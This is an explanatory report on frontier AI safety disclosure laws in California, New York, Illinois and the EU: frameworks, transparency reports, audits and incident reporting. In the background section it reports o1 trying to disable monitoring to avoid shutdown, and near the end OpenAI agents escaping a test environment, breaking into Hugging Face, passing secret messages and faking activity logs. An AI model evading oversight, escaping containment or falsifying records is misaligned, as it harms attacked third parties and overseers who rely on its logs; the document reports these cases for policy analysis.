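# Mandatory safety disclosure for frontier AI developers, and whether reorganising a company can reduce it

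## What is a safety disclosure duty, and why does internal organisation matter to it?

A safety disclosure duty legally requires a company to tell outsiders what it knows about the dangers of its products and what it does about them. Airlines and drug makers have long had such duties, but they are new for developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models. California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act and a Code of Practice.

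California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The count includes later rounds of training, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has heavier duties. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as the companies the law will reach in practice.

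### What developers know and outsiders do not

Two years before SB 53 took effect, there was already a fair amount of agreement about which information held by developers was worth reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the results of safety tests before and after release, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It also lists incidents, as well as near misses, which leave no trace that an outsider could find. Finally, it lists technical and organisational safeguards, along with the occasions on which they failed or staff did not follow them.

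OpenAI's safety document for its o1 model reported an experiment in which the model had reason to believe that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. In 5% of runs, it tried to disable the monitoring. Someone using o1 to write emails could not have discovered that figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) concludes from this and similar results that oversight has to cover a developer's internal testing and controls as well as what it sells. Internal use is the hardest part to see from outside, because a developer can use a model within the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and the public then has no product to examine.

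Companies publish some of this voluntarily. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they made public, the average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for the effects of models once in use. These scores are a rough guide, because they are two years old and are based on reports the developers submitted. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it similarly found that the major developers had already made it industry practice to have safety frameworks (documents describing how a developer assesses and manages severe risks), but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

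### Disclosure, standards and licences

Under a safety disclosure duty, a company decides what to build and when to release it, but must report what it found and did. Governments can also regulate dangerous products through licensing or required standards. Under a licensing system, the company needs permission before it acts. An American pesticide maker, for example, has to register its product with an agency that evaluates its toxicity. Under a required standard, the company doesn't need permission, but its product must meet a fixed requirement. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of stairs, which under the building code may rise no more than 7.5 inches a step.

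SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, but it also holds large frontier developers to a binding standard that they write themselves. Each developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not.

California first took a different approach. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down. The bill, recorded in AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would also have barred release, and most internal use, of any model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Stanford Law School describes the bill as a ban on deploying models that failed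 defined safety tests. This slightly overstates it, because the bill specified the outcome to avoid but left each developer to write its own testing procedure into its own protocol.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected more to what the bill targeted than to regulation itself. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false comfort, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence and asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study.

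The result was the California Report, published on 17 June 2025, which endorsed no bill. Its central problem, taken from an international scientific review, was that measures adopted on thin evidence may turn out useless, while waiting for firm evidence may leave no time to act. Disclosure is attractive because it produces the missing evidence. The report's historical cases also supported disclosure. Oil companies had studied climate change internally and not fully shared what they learned, and tobacco companies had suppressed independent research. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify", meaning that the state relies on developers' expertise but has others check their claims.

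Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law and credited the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a response to the report. The legislature changed what happens to companies that cross the threshold but kept the threshold itself at 10^26 operations, which is a little odd given the veto message. It also dropped SB 1047's further condition that training cost more than $100 million.

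Critics think the state gave up too much. Stanford Law School points out that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment or forbid the release of a model that does badly in one, and adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008. The comparison with 2008 is weak, because nobody knows how the crash would have gone without disclosure, but the point about the statute is correct. A developer may release a model with alarming test results if its framework permits this and it reports the results. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency is often insufficient without some means of verification, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review of SB 53 a year on, calls the law a first step. California may yet go back to standards. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state unveiled recommendations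 for legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

### Who receives the information

The most familiar audience is the public. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to post its safety framework on its website, along with a report on each new model it releases. Bommasani and colleagues favour this audience in most cases, arguing that journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm, and that regulators have few staff. Competitors and hackers can read the documents too, so the law lets a developer black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

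Developers can give a regulator information in confidence when it is too sensitive to publish. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only office staff who need them may see them.

An auditor is an outside specialist who goes into the company and checks its reports against the material behind them. SB 1047 would have given auditors unredacted access. SB 53 requires only that a large developer describe how it uses third parties. Two further laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate who may conduct AI audits but, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, do not require a developer to be audited.

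No auditor is compulsory, so the public has to rely on what the company writes in its safety report, and regulators mostly have to rely on the summary they receive. Neither can easily notice that an assessment was never carried out, or that a risk is no longer reported because the team that tracked it now does something else. An auditor working inside the company might notice. SB 1047 would have required the auditor's report to cover the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to do their job.

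Ordinary company reporting is meant for investors. In securities law a fact is "material", and so may have to be disclosed, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. SB 53 is concerned with harm to other people, measured in deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and it expressly excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares. The two tests can therefore give different results. A cancelled product might halve the share price without hurting anyone, while a near miss with a dangerous model might cost the company nothing. SB 53 also uses the word "material", for instance in its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but does not define it.

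### What sets a duty off

Every disclosure duty has a trigger, which is the fact, document, role or decision that makes it apply. SB 53 uses several kinds of trigger, and a company has more control over some than others.

| Trigger | Example | Can the company change it by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outside fact, such as computing power, revenue or harm | A company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and so becomes a frontier developer | Only by training a smaller model |
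| A document the developer writes | A large developer's safety framework prescribes a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, so the report on each new model has to summarise that test | Yes, by rewriting the framework, though it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days |
| An internal role or decision | A company makes an engineer responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents (in outline, serious harm from a model or loss of control over it), and she becomes a "covered employee" with special protection as a whistleblower | Yes, by giving her different work, and SB 53 does not require it to announce the change |

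"Outside" here means that the fact would be the same however the company was organised, even if outsiders cannot see it. Developers count their own computing operations, for example. The legislature evidently saw this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the definitions, whether other parties could verify that a developer falls under them. Some duties depend on both an outside fact and what the developer knows. A death that results from loss of control of a model is an outside fact, but the developer's 15 days to report it start when the developer discovers the incident, which depends on who is looking for such incidents.

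A law could rely on outside facts alone, such as computing power, and would be much harder to get around. It would reveal little, though, because computing power identifies the companies worth asking but not what their tests found. To learn that, a legislature has to refer to the tests, and in 2025 it had no settled list to prescribe; Bommasani and colleagues call the existing methods of evaluation "nascent and ad hoc". So SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to each developer's framework and asks for the results. Asking for existing documents also keeps costs down, and according to the same report, companies already produce, for their own operations, much of what a transparency law would ask for.

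Requiring a company to disclose what it already produces saves work, but it also means that the company's own arrangements partly determine what it discloses. These include which tests it writes down and whom it puts in charge of a risk. Financial reporting accepted a similar tradeoff in 1997, when American companies began to report on their parts as their own management divides them, and researchers have had time to measure the results.

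### What counts as a reorganisation

From here on, "reorganisation" means any change to a company's teams, reporting lines, internal documents or legal entities, whatever the motive. It includes merging two research groups, creating a subsidiary, and issuing a new edition of a safety framework even if all staff stay in the same teams.

Most reorganisations happen for ordinary business reasons, such as an acquisition, cost cuts, a product launch or a manager's departure. AI developers have more reason than most companies to reorganise often, since their staff and models change quickly. Any reorganisation can shorten a safety report as a side effect, and some will lengthen it. For example, a company that sets up a new team to monitor cyber risks gains covered employees and probably assessments to summarise.

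A shorter report after a reorganisation is therefore not proof of evasion. Reading the law is mostly enough to tell whether a reorganisation can reduce a company's duty, and the answer does not depend on the company's motive. Showing that a particular company reorganised in order to report less takes other evidence, such as internal messages or a pattern across many companies in which those with the most to hide are the ones that reorganise.

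## What must frontier developers publish or file under current law?

Four sets of rules require developers of the most capable models to put safety information in writing. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California, so this section covers SB 53 in detail and then explains where the others differ.

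### Which risks count

Most of the required documents concern "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than the phrase suggests. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

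- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft
- escape the control of its developer or user

Many harms fall outside this definition. If a model gave thousands of people bad medical advice and some of them died, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and bad advice isn't on the list. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step also seems to fall outside, because a human oversees it. The statute also makes exceptions for information that the public could already find in much the same form without using a foundation model, for anything the federal government lawfully does, and for harm involving a model and other software together if the model's own contribution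 was not material.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, including the figure of 50. Readers may still come across an outdated threshold of 100 people from New York's original text on "critical harm", which the state replaced in 2026. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* preserves that text.

The EU's list is broader. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, notes that the Code of Practice covers cyber offence in general and adds harmful manipulation, which the American laws leave out. A company could therefore have to assess a model's ability to persuade people under the EU code, even if California law requires nothing on the subject.

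### The safety framework

The safety framework that SB 53 makes a large frontier developer publish and follow must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
- setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
- reducing the risks that those assessments reveal
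- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output) from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
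- governing itself internally so that staff actually carry out these processes
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers

The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

The required topics cover most of a safety programme, but the statute lets the developer decide what to say about each one. For example, a developer that wrote "we rely on our own staff for these assessments" would arguably have met the requirement to describe its approach to using third parties.

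### The report at a model's release

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving an outside laboratory access to a model for testing therefore does not trigger the requirement.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish the basic part of this report. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Hardly any of this is safety information, and customers would expect to find most of it on a product page.

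A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. The public might learn from these summaries that a model came close to a dangerous threshold. However, the developer only has to summarise the assessments, and only those conducted under the framework. If the framework doesn't prescribe a test for autonomous cyberattacks, the developer doesn't have to summarise one.

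A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a report. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but the framework has to explain how the developer makes that judgement. If a company trains a released model further to improve its computer programming, whether the public gets a new report depends largely on a test the company wrote itself. The Attorney General could dispute the company's reading, but could not cite a statutory measure of modification.

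Developers can include all of this in a larger document, such as the system card (a technical report) that many already publish alongside a model. This keeps compliance costs low.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the full text for five years, which preserves it for an investigator. No agency approves the redactions beforehand. Trade secrecy is probably the easiest ground to abuse, since a company can plausibly claim that its testing methods have commercial value.

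SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. On a natural reading, both prohibitions extend to blog posts and interviews, because they are not limited to the required documents.

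An exception covers statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, and both conditions must be met. A company that ran a careful test and reported the result honestly is protected even if the result later proves wrong. An executive who sincerely believes a model is harmless, and says so without asking whether anyone has tested it, is acting in good faith, but her statement may still be unreasonable.

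However, the prohibition covers statements, so it is a weak remedy for silence. A half-truth can mislead, but a company that drops an assessment from its framework and then publishes an accurate report without it has not obviously said anything false.

A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for departing from its framework, failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, breaking the rule on false statements or failing to report an incident. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, at the bottom of the "large" category, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a defective framework that stays online for 100 days might be one violation or many.

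Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

### New York: more detail and a filing before operating

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats almost word for word California's ten framework topics, transparency report requirement, grounds for redaction and good-faith exception.

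A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. Kodama and Chen read this as requiring more detailed frameworks, which seems right, though New York's Act doesn't define how much detail is enough. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services may do so, because the Act allows it to make rules and to consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could, for instance, require developers to send it their frameworks. This power concerns information, so the office could perhaps prescribe a common format for test results, but it would have trouble using the power to set a score above which no one may release a model.

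To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must also have a current "disclosure statement" on file and pay its share of the office's costs. The Act gives the office no grounds for refusing a company that files and pays. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, three contact people and its main owners, meaning anyone with 5% or more of a privately held company, or 50% or more of a publicly traded one. It contains no safety information. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. Operating without a statement costs $1,000 a day.

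The penalty for other violations is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. As in California, only large frontier developers are liable and only the Attorney General can sue.

### Illinois: an independent audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

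The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same pattern as the other two laws, with New York's two-step penalties and a disclosure statement that developers renew every year. It also requires the summaries in a large developer's transparency report to be machine-readable, which would help researchers compare many reports. The duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028, but the duty to summarise assessments under that framework starts with the Act in 2027, because the Act sets no later date for it. This mismatch should not matter much in practice, since a company large enough to fall under the Illinois law will already have a framework for California.

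The Act's main new requirement is an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the Act's framework and reporting section. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models or employ people who do. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything published with redactions, but can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

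The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated materially and why, and how good its internal controls are. The assessment of controls must cover whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a summary, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

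An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documentation to independent verification. This is an important step because an auditor can discover that a company never ran a test it claimed to have run. But the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own framework, and the Act does not require anyone to assess whether that framework is good enough, so a developer that promises little and does what it promised should get a clean report.

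### The European Union: a regulator as the main reader

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. According to Kodama and Chen, the AI Act's safety requirements bind any frontier company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Office is the body within the Commission that supervises these models. The Code of Practice sets out steps a company can take to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of its Safety and Security chapter.

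Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model and give both to the AI Office, so the main reader is a regulator. California's equivalents go on a public website.

Meta did not sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it. A company that does not sign has to show the AI Office that it complies by other adequate means, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one. According to the Commission's guidelines, such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The underlying duty depends on computing power, so refusing to sign mainly changes how a company documents its compliance.

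The Code also covers testing in more detail than the state laws do. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include a version with minimal safeguards, and the Code recommends that they have at least 20 business days with the model before its release. Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. Their security measures must at least protect against non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Even so, words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave a lot to the signatory's judgement.

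The EU can impose much higher fines than the American states can. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

### The duties side by side

| Item | Recipient | Timing | Kind of trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework (state laws) | The public | Now in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York and 1 January 2028 in Illinois | Outside fact: computing power and revenue |
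| Basic transparency report | The public | At or before release | Outside fact: release of a new model. For a modified model, a document: the developer's own test of "substantially modified" |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public, within the transparency report | At or before release | Document: the framework determines which assessments there are to summarise |
| Disclosure statement | State agency in New York and Illinois | Every two years in New York, every year in Illinois, and after material changes | Outside fact: computing power, revenue and activity in the state |
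| Independent audit report | The public, the Illinois agency and the Attorney General | Every year from 2028 | Outside fact: computing power and revenue |
| Critical safety incident report | State agency; in the EU, the AI Office | Within hours or days | Outside fact, combined with the developer's knowledge of it |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | State agency, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Document: an assessment the developer has made |
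| EU framework and model report | AI Office | Around the time the model goes on the EU market | Outside fact: computing power. Signing the Code is the company's decision |

### Developers choose their own tests and thresholds

None of the three state laws specifies a test that a model must undergo or a result that should stop its release. SB 53 refers to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". One company might treat a model as dangerous once it can help a biology student work towards a weapon, while another might wait until it can help a trained virologist. Both would comply if they published their thresholds and acted on them. If their models were equally capable, the company with the laxer threshold could still report that its model had not crossed it.

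The California legislature moved towards this flexibility as it revised the bill. According to the digests that CalMatters reproduces, an earlier version required a protocol describing, among other things, "in specific detail" the procedures a developer uses to test for catastrophic risks. The final version requires developers to describe their approach.

The main argument for letting developers choose their own tests is that the field changes quickly. The legislature's findings in SB 53 describe a rapidly evolving frontier and recommend drawing on industry expertise. A test written into law in 2025 might be useless by 2027, and a company required to run it would have fewer staff for better tests. The California Report's view that evaluation methods were still immature also supports this argument. The White House takes a similar position for different reasons. National Law Review's *How AI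 Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes the administration's March 2026 policy framework as sceptical of prescriptive rules that add to the compliance burden without a clear benefit.

In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 made the reporting mandatory, but it gave developers flexibility and standardised little beyond the headings. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that, to track the risks, governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do. If every developer measures capability differently, a government will find it hard to tell which of two models is more dangerous, or whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's.

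The penalties may also encourage vagueness. A developer that promises a demanding test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, so a cautious lawyer would recommend promising only to "consider appropriate testing", which carries much less legal risk. New York's requirement of detail should limit this, and customers and journalists may press a developer to explain an empty framework.

Changing science is a better reason to let developers choose their tests than to let them choose what to report. A legislature could leave the methods open and still require each developer to state, for every type of catastrophic risk in the statute, what it tested and found, or that it tested nothing. Such a rule would stay current as tests change, but none of the three states has adopted one.

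### Federal proposals and the state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a safety disclosure law for frontier developers, and no federal measure had displaced the three state laws, though several attempts were under way.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denies part of a federal broadband fund to any state whose AI laws the administration finds too onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets for such a court challenge. Neither the order nor the White House's policy framework of March 2026, a four-page set of recommendations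 to Congress, itself cancels any state law.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, according to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as void where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to displace state law.

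One bill in Congress, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 8094, would specify more of what companies must report than the state laws do. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 26 March 2026. The FTC would have a year to write rules, which would apply 90 days later. Developers would have to describe their training data, the computing power they used, and each model's intended purposes and foreseen limitations or risks. They would also have to report performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks, including precautions for answering questions in twelve areas, such as medicine, biological weapons, cybersecurity and elections.

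The bill would reach further than the state laws in some respects. It would cover a model that has more than 10 million monthly users, or that performs well at tasks posing a significant risk to security or public health, even if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue test, though it exempts fully open-source models. It also does not list trade secrets as a ground for redaction. But it does not require a safety framework or an assessment of catastrophic risk, so it would be a poor substitute for SB 53.

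H.R. 8094 contains no clause that displaces state law, so states could keep enforcing their own laws unless a particular duty conflicted with a federal rule. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that companies asked for federal transparency rules so that they would have one guideline to follow, which the bill would not give them. The bill has made little progress, and LegiScan's *US HB8094* (2026) lists only its introduction and its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

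The proposal that would affect the states most comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit every six months by a licensed independent auditor. Penalties would have run to $1 million per violation per day, which would have settled how to count violations, a question SB 53 leaves open.

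The two sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the catastrophic-risk bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Like the state laws, it would require companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and report incidents. It would also add review by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" under the bill. Section 9(b) would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those three areas cover most of what the state laws do.

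The sponsors may be retreating from this. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes the clause to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would then override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and it is unclear how to rank disclosure laws by protectiveness. For example, a federal law might require more frequent audits than Illinois does but require less of the auditor's findings to be published.

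Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard at a debate in Washington on 1 December, because differing state rules are costly, especially for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was online age verification, where states do make conflicting demands. The argument is weaker for frontier safety, where three states have adopted nearly the same text and most small companies are exempt. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He plans to reintroduce his bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

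If the current Congress does not pass H.R. 8094 and the FRONTIER Act before it ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse, and their sponsors would have to start again in a Congress with new Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but they find it unclear what form that action will take and expect that the states may move faster.

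## Which safety incidents must be reported?

Developers write the documents described so far on a schedule or when they release a model, but they owe an incident report only when something goes wrong. Reorganising ought to affect this duty least, because a death or a theft is a fact regardless of how the company is organised. In practice, a lot depends on how the law defines an incident and whether anyone in the company notices it.

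California's definition got its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no supervision.) The state concluded that OpenAI was not required to report the break-in.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of event that a frontier developer must report:

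- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

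All of these except deception require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury. A model that copied itself onto a stranger's servers would not count as a loss of control until it hurt someone.

The catastrophic risk item has a very high bar because the definition uses figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The statute doesn't say whether the harm must reach that scale before the risk has "materialized", but that is the natural reading. On that reading, a cyberattack that a model carried out by itself would not be reportable under this item if it cost its victims $300 million.

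Requiring developers to report only incidents that cause harm keeps the number of reports down and gives developers a fairly clear test. But the state will usually learn of an incident that kills 50 people without a report from the developer. Reports are most useful for events that outsiders cannot see, such as thefts and escapes that caused no harm, which is why Kolt and colleagues include near misses in their list of what developers should report.

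The deception item is the only one that covers a danger before anyone is hurt. It sensibly excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", such as those OpenAI ran on o1, because a company that had to report every such result would have a reason to test less. But if a model falsified its records during a chemistry test, the exclusion would not apply. The developer would have to judge whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute leaves undefined.

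SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a safety incident slightly more broadly than its reporting rules do. The definition covers any foundation model, including those below the computing threshold, and includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage. An employee can therefore be responsible for managing the risk of an incident that her employer would not have to report.

### Fifteen days, 72 hours or two days

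A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Smaller frontier developers must report too, though the law's penalties don't apply to them.

If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and a loss of control counts only after it has killed or injured someone. If a model escaped and started interfering with hospital equipment, the rule would not seem to apply until a patient was harmed, unless the model had also deceived its developer. Most companies would call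 the police anyway, and other laws might require them to.

The office must review the reports it gets from developers. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office can choose whether to review those reports. It can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised totals.

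New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice turns this into days:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

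The Code gives signatories less time to report a cyberattack than a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading. Its explicit mention of cybersecurity breaches matters more than the deadline, because California has no equivalent below the catastrophic scale. While SB 53 was still a bill, a California Senate press release gave "major cyber-attacks" as an example of what companies would have to report, but the final text covers far fewer of them than the release suggested.

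### The Hugging Face attack under California law

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The incident involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to allegations reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

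Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The statute makes most of this conclusion easy to understand. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but there were no reports of injuries and no sign of a billion dollars in damage.

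The deception item is harder to dismiss. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities and risks, investigated independently and found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. This happened during an evaluation, but the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception arguably doesn't apply, because this one was designed to test hacking skills. Mission Local describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation, which makes the exclusion sound broader than it is.

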